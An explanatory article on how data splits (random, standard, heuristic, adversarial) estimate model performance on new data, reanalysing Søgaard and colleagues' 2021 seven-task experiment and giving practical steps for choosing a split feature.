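# Heuristic and adversarial data splits: how to build them and when a dataset allows it

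## What a held-out score estimates

A data split divides a machine learning dataset into examples for training a model and examples for testing it. The usual method is to shuffle the dataset and set aside a fixed fraction for testing, which *Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026) still describes as the default. This random split tends to make a model look better than it will be on new data, so researchers turn to heuristic and adversarial splits. A heuristic split holds out examples by a simple rule, such as every sentence above a certain length. An adversarial split makes the training and test sets as different from each other as possible.

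One example is a part-of-speech tagger, a program that marks each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Annotators tag some text by hand, and the tagger learns from part of it. Its accuracy is the share of words in the rest to which it gives the same tag as the annotators. For English, the usual text is the Wall Street Journal portion of the Penn Treebank, a collection of news articles from the 1980s.

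### Training, development and test sets

A model can do very well on its own training examples by memorising them. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained models directly on the test data of five benchmarks. The models reached 100% accuracy on the two image benchmarks and at least 98.9% on the three language benchmarks. On RTE, a language benchmark where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, the same eight architectures reached only 59% to 74% on examples they had not trained on. Their near-perfect accuracy on the training examples was therefore useless for predicting their accuracy on new ones.

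Researchers divide the data into three sets. In the scheme set out in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström, 2024), they fit the model's parameters on the training set. They use the development set, often called the validation set, to make design decisions, such as choosing the architecture or the hyperparameters (settings like the learning rate that are chosen before training starts). They compute the final score on the test set.

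The development set exists because choosing between settings is also a way of fitting to data. Someone who tries thirty settings and keeps the one with the highest test score has partly picked the setting that got lucky on the test examples. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that test data can reveal when a model overfits its training data, but no data is left to reveal overfitting to the test data.

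In practice the damage can be modest. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models and compared the two ways of choosing among thirty random settings. Choosing by test score raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE. When they chose every model's settings by test score, only two pairs of neighbours in the rankings swapped places across the five benchmarks. A published ranking may therefore hold even though the scores are too high. However, the experiment used random search, and they concede that a researcher who adjusts settings after each look at the test set could overfit more.

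### Independent examples from one distribution

A test score is an average over a finite number of examples, used to estimate the average over everything the same source could produce. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that together justify this estimate: the test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them; the examples must be drawn independently from a single distribution; and there must be enough of them.

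The condition about independent draws is usually called i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed", and most problems with splits arise when it fails. If an urn held every sentence the Wall Street Journal might print, with the common kinds of sentence appearing many times, the mix in the urn would be the distribution. Examples are identically distributed if they all come from this urn, and independent if seeing one gives no hint about the next. When both hold, a random split works because the test set is another sample from the same urn.

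Examples in a text dataset are rarely independent. *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences* points out that once a content word has appeared in an article, it is much more likely to appear there again. The paper illustrates the consequence with five flips of a fair coin, which all land heads once in 32 tries on average. If the flips tend to agree, this happens more often, even though the average number of heads stays the same. Flukes are likewise more common in a test set of related examples, so it is less informative than its size suggests.

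A held-out score becomes less reliable when related examples land on opposite sides of the split. In speech data, if recordings of one speaker appear on both sides, a model that has adapted to that speaker's voice scores better than it would on strangers. Tweets have the same problem because retweets and replies link them. Karimi, Yin and Baum (2015), in *Evaluation Methods for Statistically Dependent Text*, warned that this dependence breaks the conditions for cross-validation, which divides a dataset into portions and tests on each in turn. *How to evaluate sentiment classifiers for Twitter time-ordered data?* (2018) reports that cross-validation typically overestimates performance on such data, while training on earlier tweets and testing on later ones underestimates it.

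### More of the same, or data in use

If all three conditions hold, the score estimates only how well the model would do on more text from the same urn. Users often want to know how it would do on other text. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the step from a benchmark to other data as a separate inference, which they call extrapolation, and it needs its own evidence.

In *Cross-Domain Evaluation of POS Taggers*, Hansen and van der Goot (2023) trained two taggers on the Wall Street Journal and tested them on held-out newspaper text and on 2,084 words from a fan wiki about the video game series *The Elder Scrolls*. Accuracy was lower on the wiki for both taggers, falling from 96.95% to 94.19% for the Stanford tagger and from 96.77% to 94.58% for Bilty. The Stanford tagger's error rate nearly doubled. Its accuracy barely changed on words that appeared in its training data (97.1% against 96.3%),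 but it fell from 90.4% to 78.4% on unfamiliar words, which made up 2% of the newspaper test data and 12% of the wiki text. The held-out newspaper score was a good estimate of accuracy on newspaper text but a poor guide to accuracy on the wiki.

Comparing a wiki about an invented world with financial news may seem unfair because the two are so different. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) considers a milder case, in which a tagger is trained on articles from one newspaper and applied to articles from another. Most people who installed such a tagger would expect it to work on the second newspaper.

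A new test set can differ from the original even when it is collected in nearly the same way. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, by following the original collection procedure as closely as possible. Models scored about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, though their ranking stayed almost exactly the same. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images. Years of competition could also have fitted the models to the old test set, but the newer models, which had had the most opportunity for that, lost the least.

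Ferrer and colleagues conclude from similar considerations that the test data should differ from the training data about as much as the data in use will. A random split achieves this only if users will give the model the same kind of data it was trained on.

### Twenty random splits of the Wall Street Journal

Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, raised the narrower concern that a single fixed split may not be enough to tell which of two taggers is better on Wall Street Journal text. The field had long relied on a split from a 2002 paper by Michael Collins, with sections 00–18 for training, 19–21 for development and 22–24 for testing, roughly 80%, 10% and 10% of the corpus. When everybody reports on the same test set, researchers may unintentionally fit their systems to its quirks. Publication makes this worse, since papers that fail to beat the best score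 on the standard split seldom appear.

Gorman and Bedrick picked nine taggers published between 2000 and 2018, each of which had claimed the best accuracy of its day. Three would not compile or run properly. The remaining six, from least to most accurate, were TnT, the Collins tagger, LAPOS, the Stanford tagger, NLP4J and Flair. On the standard split, the taggers ranked in the same order as in their published results. Accuracy ranged from 96.46% for TnT to 97.74% for Flair, a gain of 1.28 points over nearly two decades. Gorman and Bedrick compared each pair of taggers with McNemar's test, which uses only the words that one tagger got right and the other got wrong. If neither tagger is better, those disagreements should divide about evenly. On the Penn Treebank, every pair of taggers differed significantly.

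They then repeated the comparison on twenty random splits of the same proportions, both for the Penn Treebank and for OntoNotes, which contains much of the same newspaper text with fresh annotation. Running twenty tests makes a false positive more likely, so they applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test. The two right-hand columns below show how many of the twenty random splits had the second tagger significantly better than the first.

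| Taggers compared | Gap on the standard split, Penn Treebank (points) | Penn Treebank | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TnT, Collins | 0.68 | 20 | 20 |
| Collins, LAPOS | 0.08 | 20 | 7 |
| LAPOS, Stanford | 0.13 | 1 | 0 |
| Stanford, NLP4J | 0.07 | 19 | 20 |
| NLP4J, Flair | 0.32 | 20 | 20 |

The Stanford tagger's lead over LAPOS almost disappeared, and it did worse than LAPOS on two of the Penn Treebank splits and fourteen of the OntoNotes splits. The stricter test cannot fully explain this, because smaller gaps on the standard split (0.08 and 0.07 points) remained significant after the same correction on the Penn Treebank. Gorman and Bedrick think the lead was overfit to the standard split. The other four comparisons held up on the Penn Treebank, and only one of them was less consistent on OntoNotes, so the result is more a reason for caution about taggers with close scores than a reason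 to distrust the rankings as a whole.

Accuracy was also slightly higher on the random splits than on the standard one. (The survey by Hupkes and colleagues (2022), *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, mistakenly reports much worse scores on random splits.) Gorman and Bedrick suspect that accuracy was higher because the sentences were shuffled individually. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in a single training document and once in the whole test set. A random split would scatter that document's sentences over both sides, so the training data would include the unusual words that appear in the test. This is the same dependence problem, and here it raises scores on the random split.

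They recommend that anyone who wants to establish a new tagger as the best add significance tests over many random splits, with the correction, to the usual evaluation. They admit that this is computationally demanding. Retraining Flair that many times took substantial grid computing.

In *Is the Best Better?*, Szymański and Gorman (2020) followed up with a Bayesian analysis of the same six taggers. They estimated a probability of a little over 80% that LAPOS and the Stanford tagger are practically equivalent, meaning within about 0.2 points of each other. They write that such estimates hold only insofar as the datasets represent some coherent population of datasets.

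### Where test data can come from

Søgaard and colleagues challenged that condition. They define the true difference between two systems as the difference on data that users would expect the systems to handle, and an annotated corpus may not represent such data at all. They therefore compared four ways of splitting a dataset and judged each against a new sample. The five kinds of test set would look like this for the tagging data.

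| Test set | How it comes about | With the Wall Street Journal text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard split | A fixed division, published with the dataset or made customary by early papers | Sections 22–24 |
| Random split | Every example has the same chance of landing in the test set | A tenth of the sentences, picked by lot |
| Heuristic split | A rule on a measurable feature, usually a threshold, with examples beyond it held out | The longest tenth of the sentences |
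| Adversarial split | A division that makes the two sides as different as possible under a chosen measure | A cluster of similar sentences, with the rest left for training |
| New sample | Test data collected separately, of a kind the model's users would expect it to handle | Articles from the Xinhua news agency |

Standard splits often follow the order in which the texts appeared, so they tend to keep whole articles on one side of the split. A new sample is the standard for judging these splits because it comes closest to conditions after release. It also takes the most work, since somebody has to collect and label it. The argument for heuristic and adversarial splits is that they might approximate a new sample using existing data. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice between random and adversarial testing depends on the purpose of the evaluation.

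### Divergence and covariate shift

Making two sets of examples "as different as possible" requires a measure of difference. A divergence measures how different the sets are as distributions. It is zero when they have the same mix and grows as the mixes become more different. Its value depends on which features are compared, since two sets of sentences can match in length but share hardly any nouns. Søgaard and colleagues built their adversarial splits with the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other.

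Training a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart is another way to measure how different they are. If it does no better than guessing, the sets are alike in the features it uses. Søgaard and colleagues used common words as the features, and their classifier told the development section of the Penn Treebank apart from the test section with 64% accuracy and from the Xinhua articles with 69%. By that measure, the Xinhua articles differed from the development section only slightly more than the standard test set did.

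In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and correct output stays the same. Text with more unfamiliar names, tagged by the same conventions, would be an example. The relation can also change. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. This happens in the tagging data too. Hansen and van der Goot trace some of their taggers' errors to the Wall Street Journal annotators, who did not always follow the official guidelines for the word "both" before "and", while the wiki's annotators worked from those guidelines.

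A rule about inputs, such as a length threshold, decides only which side of the split each example goes to and leaves the original annotators' labels unchanged. A heuristic split based on such a rule, or an adversarial split computed from the inputs, can therefore imitate a covariate shift but little else. A divergence computed only on inputs will miss a change in labelling convention. If new data also differ in how inputs relate to correct outputs, the score may overestimate performance on them even when the split is harsh. Søgaard and colleagues concluded from their results that the covariate shift assumption does fail in language processing.

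## The 2021 experiment on seven language tasks

Søgaard and colleagues drew that conclusion from an experiment on seven language tasks, which they presented at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in April 2021. For each task, they trained a model and scored it on every available kind of split and on a new sample. The closer a split's score is to the score on the new sample, the better the split, regardless of how high or low the scores are.

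### The tasks and the new samples

The 2021 experiment kept part-of-speech tagging from Gorman and Bedrick's study. It added six other tasks for variety and because researchers had not spent decades fitting systems to those tasks' test sets.

Two of the six are probing tasks, which test what information a sentence embedding holds. A simple classifier receives only the embedding and must tell which of a fixed set of words the sentence contains (word classification) or whether two neighbouring words have been swapped (swap detection). The other four tasks are writing a headline from the first sentence of a news article, predicting how much effort it would take to correct a translation (quality estimation), predicting the emoji in a tweet, and sorting news headlines by genre.

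| Task | Model | Data for the splits | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | NCRF++, a neural tagger | Wall Street Journal | Xinhua news articles |
| Word classification | Logistic regression on BERT embeddings | Toronto Book Corpus | Gutenberg Corpus |
| Swap detection | Logistic regression on BERT embeddings | Toronto Book Corpus | Gutenberg Corpus |
| Headline generation | LSTM network | Gigaword news before 2004 | Gigaword news from 2004 |
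| Quality estimation | Small network on LASER embeddings | Spanish–English translations from a 2014 competition | A second, unofficial test set from that competition |
| Emoji prediction | Small network on LASER embeddings | Tweets before 16 June | 67,980 tweets from 16 June |
| News classification | Small network on LASER embeddings | 100,000 headlines from before the last year of the corpus | Headlines from the last year |

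(For quality estimation, their own overview of the data lists competitions from 2016 and 2018. Their description of the experiment and their appendix both give 2014.)

BERT is a language model from 2018, LASER is a system for embedding sentences in many languages, and an LSTM is a network that reads text one word at a time. The small networks had two hidden layers of 50 or 100 units. These models and their scores are long out of date, but the differences between one model's scores on different test sets are still of interest.

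For the heuristic split, Søgaard and colleagues held out roughly the longest tenth of the sentences, so every test sentence was longer than any training sentence. For the adversarial split, they held out a group of neighbouring examples, as measured by Wasserstein distance. They averaged the results for random, heuristic and adversarial splits over five runs.

### A common scale for the scores

Accuracies on different test sets are hard to compare because guessing may work better on one than on another. Søgaard and colleagues therefore converted them into error reductions:

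r = (p_s − p_b) / (1 − p_b)

Here p_s is the system's performance and p_b is the performance of a baseline that guesses labels at random. The denominator is the baseline's error, so r is the share of that error the system removes. A perfect system scores 1, one that matches the baseline scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. In swap detection, if guessing is right half the time, an r of 0.808 corresponds to 90.4% accuracy and an r of 0.450 to 72.5%.

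Two tasks are scored differently. For headline generation, the baseline copies the article's first sentence, and p is ROUGE-2, which measures how many pairs of adjacent words a headline shares with the real one. For quality estimation, Søgaard and colleagues reported the root mean squared error (RMSE) instead of using the formula. RMSE measures how far the predicted effort is from the true effort, so lower is better.

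| Task | New sample | Standard | Random | Heuristic | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.927 | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 |
| Word classification | 0.279 | 0.520 | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 |
| Swap detection | 0.450 | 0.800 | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 |
| Headline generation | 0.069 | 0.073 | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 |
| Emoji prediction | 0.091 | – | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 |
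| News classification | 0.618 | – | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 |
| Quality estimation (RMSE, lower is better) | 0.767 | 0.502 | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 |

Random splits were too optimistic on all seven tasks, and standard splits were too optimistic on all five tasks that had them. Length-based splits were too optimistic on five of the seven tasks, and adversarial splits on four.

Results on random splits and new samples differ by 25 and 36 points on the two probing tasks, but by less than four points on tagging, headlines and emojis. Søgaard and colleagues write that the difference is often more than 20 points, but in their results it is that large only on the probing tasks. A small difference can still matter to a user. The tagger's error was 3.8% of the baseline's on random splits and 7.3% on the Xinhua articles, nearly twice as much. On headlines, however, the standard split was off by only 0.004,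 and the paper does not report how much results vary between runs.

Holding out the longest texts made two tasks noticeably easier than a random split did. The emoji score rose from 0.125 to 0.196 and the news score from 0.681 to 0.720. Quality estimation also became slightly easier, with an RMSE of 0.621 against 0.626 with the random split. Perhaps a longer tweet or headline gives the model more words to work with. A heuristic split is therefore not always a harder test than a random one, since the chosen feature may make the task easier.

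### Recomputing the averages

Søgaard and colleagues summarise each kind of split by its mean squared error, which is the squared difference between the score on the split and the score on the new sample, averaged over the tasks. In the April 2021 preprint this error is 0.179 for standard splits, 0.030 for random, 0.015 for heuristic and 0.011 for adversarial. They conclude that adversarial splits estimate the error on new samples best.

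Some of these averages don't match the scores in the same table. The columns below show the printed averages, the averages recomputed from the rounded scores, and two versions that leave out some tasks.

| Split | As printed | Recomputed | Without quality estimation | Without the two probing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.024 |
| Random | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.005 |
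| Heuristic | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| Adversarial | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.004 |

The printed value for standard splits is more than three times too high. It equals the average absolute difference over the five tasks (0.179), so somebody probably forgot to square the differences. The adversarial value is slightly too low, by more than rounding could explain.

With the corrected value, standard splits come to 0.050 and random splits to 0.031, so standard splits no longer look six times worse. The comparison is still unfair because the first figure covers five tasks and the second covers seven. On the same five tasks, random splits come to 0.042. Søgaard and colleagues say in their introduction that standard splits are slightly better than random ones, which is true for all five tasks except quality estimation.

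The averages also depend heavily on a few tasks, because squaring the differences gives most of the weight to large ones. Swap detection accounts for about three quarters of the adversarial average. Quality estimation arguably should not be included, since a difference in RMSE is not on the same scale as a difference in error reduction. Without quality estimation, heuristic and adversarial splits both average 0.014.

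Leaving out the two probing tasks has a larger effect. Random splits then have a smaller error than length-based splits, and adversarial splits have only a slightly smaller error than random ones. Leaving out quality estimation as well gives random splits the smallest error, at 0.002 against 0.006 for heuristic and 0.005 for adversarial splits. The finding that random splits are too optimistic holds for every task in the table, but the finding that biased splits are more accurate depends largely on the two probing tasks, which share a model, a source of text and a new sample.

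### Whether the new samples were fair

If the new samples were very unlike the original data, a large drop in performance would be expected and would not show a problem with the split. Søgaard and colleagues took all of them from sources similar to the original data. In the classifier check described earlier, the Xinhua articles stood out only slightly more than the standard test section, so they seem a reasonable test for a newspaper tagger.

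Søgaard and colleagues report no such check for the probing tasks, where the gaps are largest. The Toronto Book Corpus consists of recent fiction from the web, while Project Gutenberg mostly carries books old enough to be out of copyright, so a classifier might well mistake an older author's ordinary word order for a swap. BERT's training data also included the Toronto Book Corpus, which could have raised scores on every split of that corpus but not on the new sample. It is also hard to say what users would expect of a probing classifier, since researchers build these to study embeddings, not for practical use.

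The samples for emojis, headlines and news are more convincing because they come from the same source as the training data, but from a later period. A model is applied to just this kind of data after its release.

### A reversed ranking

If every system's score were too high by the same amount, this would do little harm to anyone choosing between the systems. The ImageNet models described in the previous section kept almost exactly the same ranking on the new photographs, but Søgaard and colleagues give an example in which the ranking changed.

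Their tagger ends in a conditional random field (CRF), a layer that scores the whole sequence of tags, so it can learn, for instance, that a noun often follows an adjective. Without the CRF, the tagger chooses each tag separately. They compared the tagger with and without this layer.

| Tagger | Random splits | Xinhua articles |
|---|---|---|
| With CRF | 0.962 | 0.927 |
| Without CRF | 0.952 | 0.930 |

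The version with the CRF is better by 0.010 on random splits and worse by 0.003 on the Xinhua articles. The paper reports that the second difference is statistically significant. One possible explanation is that the CRF learned patterns of tag order peculiar to the Wall Street Journal or its annotators, but the paper does not investigate the cause.

This comparison covers one pair of taggers on one new sample, and the difference on Xinhua is small, but it shows that a random split can favour the wrong system. Unfortunately, the paper does not report how the two taggers compare on the heuristic or adversarial splits. A researcher without a new sample would need those results to know whether such splits pick the right tagger.

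### Headlines and tweets over time

In two further experiments in their appendix, Søgaard and colleagues looked at time as a reason new samples are harder. For headlines, they trained three copies of the same model on news from 1994 to 2003 and tested them on news from 2004. One copy got a random half of the data, another the articles from 1994–1998 and the third those from 1999–2003. The training sets were similar in size, at 1.63 to 1.76 million examples, and in their mix of publishers.

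| Training data | ROUGE-2 on 2004 headlines |
|---|---|
| None (copy the first sentence) | 0.110 |
| Random half of 1994–2003 | 0.205 |
| 1994–1998 | 0.161 |
| 1999–2003 | 0.208 |

Making the training data five years older removed about half of the model's advantage over plain copying. A random split of the 1994–2003 data could not have revealed this, because it puts articles from every year in both the training and test sets.

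Part of the cause was spelling. "US" increasingly replaced "U.S." in headlines, and the model trained on the later years produced "US" more often. ROUGE compares a model's words with those in the real headline, so a model that writes "U.S." where the real headline has "US" loses credit even if its answer is good.

These results are hard to reconcile with the main table. By the error-reduction formula, the model trained on 1999–2003 removes 11% of the copying baseline's error on the 2004 headlines. The main table gives 6.9% for a model trained on nearly the same years and also tested on 2004 headlines, and 9.5% for random splits. Søgaard and colleagues do not explain the difference. If 11% is right, the 2004 headlines were no harder than a random split, and headline generation would no longer be one of the seven tasks on which random splits were too optimistic.

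For the emoji task, they split 62 days of tweets by day and kept the days with more than 25,000 tweets and both classes of emoji. They trained a separate model on each day and tested it on the tweets of 16 June. The time between the training and test days correlated significantly with performance (p < 0.05), so language on Twitter evidently changes within weeks. They add that drift over time is only one reason samples differ.

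### Does the experiment refute covariate shift?

Søgaard and colleagues found that even their hardest splits often gave a lower error than new samples. Their strongest claim is that this "invalidates the covariate shift assumption".

Suppose a tagger gets 5% of the words wrong in short sentences and 20% in long ones. If new data differ from the old only in the mix of short and long sentences, the error on new data must be between 5% and 20%. An error of 30% would mean that something besides the mix had changed. Likewise, a split that holds out the hardest part of a dataset should give an upper limit for the error on new data, as long as the relation between input and correct output stays the same. The error on new samples exceeded this supposed limit on four of the seven tasks.

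This argument also requires that the split hold out the hardest part of the dataset and that the new data contain only kinds of input that are already in the dataset. Both premises are doubtful here.

**The adversarial splits were not the worst possible.** Finding the most divergent split is computationally intractable, as Søgaard and colleagues acknowledge, so they picked an example at random and held out its nearest neighbours. They averaged over five such splits, so the reported scores are not those of the hardest split. The most distant examples also need not be the ones a model gets wrong. On both probing tasks, the plain length threshold gave lower scores than the adversarial split, so a harder split was available.

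The hardest possible split may be much harder than one that tests on a group of neighbouring sentences. If guessing gets half the answers right in swap detection, the model got about a tenth of the sentences wrong on random splits. Someone who knew which ones could fill a test set of a tenth of the data almost entirely with errors. A model retrained on the rest would make somewhat different mistakes, but a group of neighbours around a random sentence is far less extreme than such a test set. A new sample can easily be harder than that group without any change in the relation between input and output.

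Importance weighting is a more direct way to test the assumption. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, showed how to use old data to estimate the error on new data when only the inputs have shifted. Each old example x gets the weight p_test(x) / p_train(x), which is how common such inputs are in the new data divided by how common they are in the old. For example, a sentence counts double if its kind is twice as common in the new data.

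They proved that this gives an almost unbiased estimate of the error on new data. This works because an average over the old data counts each kind of input in proportion to p_train(x), and multiplying by the weight replaces that factor with p_test(x). The proof requires that the relation between input and output stays the same and that the ratio is known and finite. In a simulation with training inputs centred on 1 and test inputs centred on 2, they used the method to choose a model's settings. The average test error was 0.077, compared with 0.356 for ordinary cross-validation and 0.069 for the best possible choice.

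For tagging, this would mean weighting the Wall Street Journal sentences to resemble Xinhua and checking whether the weighted error matches the error on the Xinhua articles. Søgaard and colleagues say their target is the hypothesis that one can estimate performance by reweighting the data, but they report no reweighting. Reweighting would have been more informative than the comparison with a rough worst case, although the weights are much harder to estimate for whole sentences than for the single number in the simulation.

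**New inputs may lie outside the dataset's range.** If a kind of sentence never occurs in the Wall Street Journal, its p_train is zero and the ratio is infinite, so no weighting of the old sentences can represent it and no split can hold it out. The error on new data can then exceed the error on any possible split, even if annotators would tag every sentence by the same rules.

In such a case it is not clear what a changed relation would mean. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual definition fails. It averages the difference between the old and new labelling rules over the inputs, but the old data determine the old rule only for inputs that can occur in them. For other inputs the old rule could be anything, so the average can take arbitrary values and nobody can estimate it from data.

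Chen and Xia propose matching old inputs with new ones by optimal transport, the idea behind the Wasserstein distance, and comparing the labels within each pair. The two inputs in most pairs are close together, and both actually occur, so one can estimate the result from samples. But the comparison measures something slightly different, because when the inputs in a pair differ, their correct labels may differ too, even if the labeling rule stays the same.

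**The relation may have changed.** This would support the conclusion of Søgaard and colleagues, and it is likely for some of their tasks. The Xinhua articles come from OntoNotes, whose annotators may not have had the same habits as the Penn Treebank's. Søgaard and colleagues accept that annotators could explain the tagging result but write that the other tasks have no annotator bias. This seems right for emojis and headlines, since those labels come with the text, but it is odd for quality estimation, where the label is somebody's perception of how much work a translation needs.

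The relation between input and output can also change without any annotators. The headlines are the experiment's best example. If the expected headline for the same first sentence changed from "U.S." to "US", the correct output for that input changed.

Whether this counts as a failure of covariate shift depends on what the input includes. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* describes a common way to handle a changed relation by adding a domain marker to each example. A model that reads "software" or "mascara" before "it doesn't run" can apply one consistent rule, and only the mix of inputs changes. One could add the year to each news article in the same way, but then every article from 2004 would carry a year that never occurs in the training data, so the inputs would again fall outside the training range.

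To find out how much each cause contributes, one needs labelled examples from both sides. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, give a method that divides a drop in performance into three parts. Their example is a model that predicts whether people have a job from census data. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it learned, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The drop could arise in these ways:

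- Maryland has more people of the kinds that the model already found difficult in West Virginia.
- People with the same recorded characteristics are more or less likely to have a job in Maryland.
- Maryland has people of kinds that are rare or absent in West Virginia, and the model does badly on them.

Only a change in the chance of employment for otherwise similar people would count against covariate shift. To separate the parts of the performance drop, Cai and colleagues first look for inputs common to both places. They weight each input x in proportion to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p(x) and q(x) are how common x is in the old and new data, so the weight is small whenever either is small. In practice, they train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and treat the inputs it can't classify confidently as shared. They compare the model's old and new error on these shared inputs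 to measure the effect of a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. The rest of the drop comes from moving between the shared inputs and the full old and new data.

Such an analysis is possible for the seven tasks because every new sample has labels. Without it, unfamiliar prose could explain almost all of the drop in swap detection from 0.808 to 0.450, with no change in what counts as a swap. That seems the likelier explanation, because a computer made the swaps by the same procedure in both corpora.

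The claim also goes further than one of the works it is aimed at. Søgaard and colleagues cite *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* (Shah, Schwartz and Hovy, 2019) for the reweighting hypothesis, but Shah and colleagues don't suggest that reweighting would repair every difference between old and new data. They recommend it as a remedy for selection bias, where the people who wrote the training text differ from those whose text the model will handle. They treat faulty labels as a separate problem with its own remedies, and warn that the two problems often occur together and are hard to tell apart.

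The experiment does support a practical warning that neither a length threshold nor a cluster of neighbours gives a safe upper limit for the error on new data. This holds whatever causes the extra error, because someone who has only the original dataset can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and labels, or hold out inputs that the dataset doesn't contain.

### What they recommend

Søgaard and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include several independent test sets. If that is not feasible, they recommend several biased splits rather than several random ones as a fallback. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* mentions only the biased splits when it describes their position, which makes them sound keener on artificial splits than they were.

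Using several test sets is more realistic, and it also lets researchers test whether one system beats another consistently across datasets. A single new sample can also mislead. In an additional experiment on quality estimation, Søgaard and colleagues got an RMSE of 0.813 on a new sample of German–English translations, compared with 0.767 on the Spanish–English one. The errors on the standard, heuristic and adversarial splits were all between 0.626 and 0.652, well below the error on either new sample, and the adversarial split here was no harder than the standard one.

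The experiment judged everything else against new samples, so its results could not have counted against using them. The preference for biased splits over random ones is an empirical claim, but the evidence for it here is thinner than the printed averages suggest, and later studies disagree about which kind of split predicts new data best. Søgaard and colleagues also argue that biased splits can help to find out which characteristics of the data affect performance, a reason for using them that does not depend on those averages. For example, the word-classification score fell from 0.527 on random splits to 0.232 on the longest sentences, a weakness that a random split would have hidden.

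## Choosing a feature for a heuristic split

Søgaard and colleagues based every heuristic split in their main comparison on sentence length. Length is easy to count, but it may have little to do with how new data will differ from old. The choice of feature should start from how the data is likely to change once the model is in use.

### From an expected change to a split

Suppose a company has trained a tagger on newspaper text and wants to use it on contracts, but has no labelled contracts to test it on. It could build a heuristic split in five steps:

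1. Name the change expected in use. Here, contracts have longer sentences than news articles.
2. Choose a feature that tracks this change and that every example has, such as the number of words in the sentence.
3. Rank the examples by the feature.
4. Cut the ranking at the wanted test share. For a test share of 10%, the longest tenth of the sentences goes into the test set and the rest into the training set.
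5. Check the labels on both sides. Every label in the test set should also occur in the training set, in roughly the same proportion.

The fourth step can fail, for instance when most examples have the same value. The fifth matters because many features are related to the label. If angry reviews tend to be longer than happy ones, the longest tenth will be mostly angry reviews, and the score will reflect both the greater length and the different mix of labels. Godbole and Jia (2022), in *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, avoided this on two datasets by ranking the examples of each label separately and holding out the same fraction of each. The threshold then differs between labels, so a long angry review may land in the training set while a shorter happy one lands in the test set.

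The development set has to come from either the training side or the held-out side of the split. Godbole and Jia randomly divided the held-out examples into a development set and a test set, because choosing settings on easier data can make models look worse at generalising than they are. However, the company in the example has no labelled contracts, so a development set from the training side would be closer to its situation.

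It is best to choose the feature before computing any scores. The library by Larson and Shah includes 50 ready-made rankings, such as readability for text, brightness for images and tempo for audio. They warn that having many splitting methods to choose from makes it easy to pick one on which a model looks worse. They recommend reporting the splitting method and its settings, and giving the score on a random split alongside the score on any other split.

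These are the main features for text:

| Feature | Held-out examples | Change it stands for | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | The longest | Longer inputs or outputs | Sentence structure, labels |
| Rare words | Those with the rarest words | Unfamiliar names and terms | Length, topic, misspellings |
| Date | The newest | Use after release | Topics, labels, labelling habits |
| Source or author | All examples from some sources | A new publisher or writer | Topic, style, annotators |
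| Popularity | Those on the least-read topics | Questions about obscure subjects | Type of question |
| Likelihood under a language model | The least likely | Unusual wording of any kind | Length, difficulty, errors in the data |

### Length

In their appendix, Søgaard and colleagues tried other heuristics on the two probing tasks. One was to pick a sentence length at random, move every sentence of that length to the test set, and repeat until the test set held about a tenth of the data. The scores are error reductions, as before.

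| Test sentences | Word classification | Swap detection |
|---|---|---|
| Standard split | 0.520 | 0.800 |
| Randomly chosen lengths | 0.554 | 0.798 |
| Sentences with rare words | 0.339 | 0.731 |
| Longest sentences | 0.232 | 0.695 |

Holding out random lengths made almost no difference, although the model had never trained on sentences of exactly those lengths. If the held-out lengths are 9, 14 and 23 words, the training set still has sentences of 8, 10, 13 and 15 words, so most test sentences have close neighbours in length. Randomly chosen lengths are also no harder on average than the rest. When the test set contains the longest sentences, the model trains only on shorter ones and may have to extrapolate well beyond their lengths.

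Accuracy can drop sharply when test strings differ in length from the training strings. In *Sequence Length is a Domain*, Variš and Bojar (2021) trained Transformers on simple string-editing tasks, using strings of 11 to 15 characters. The model that learned to copy strings got 100% right on new strings of those lengths, 62.6% on strings of up to 10 characters and none on strings of 16 to 20. Models for five other operations, such as deleting the last character, also got none of the longer strings right.

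*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) models the error as growing with the gap between training length and test length, whether the test inputs are shorter or longer. This fits the result for random lengths, where the gap is usually small, but shorter and longer inputs are often not equally hard. Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024) repeated the string experiments with other lengths in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*. Models trained on a single operation often copied shorter strings without error but failed as soon as the strings were longer than any in training. Holding out the shortest examples is therefore not a substitute for holding out the longest.

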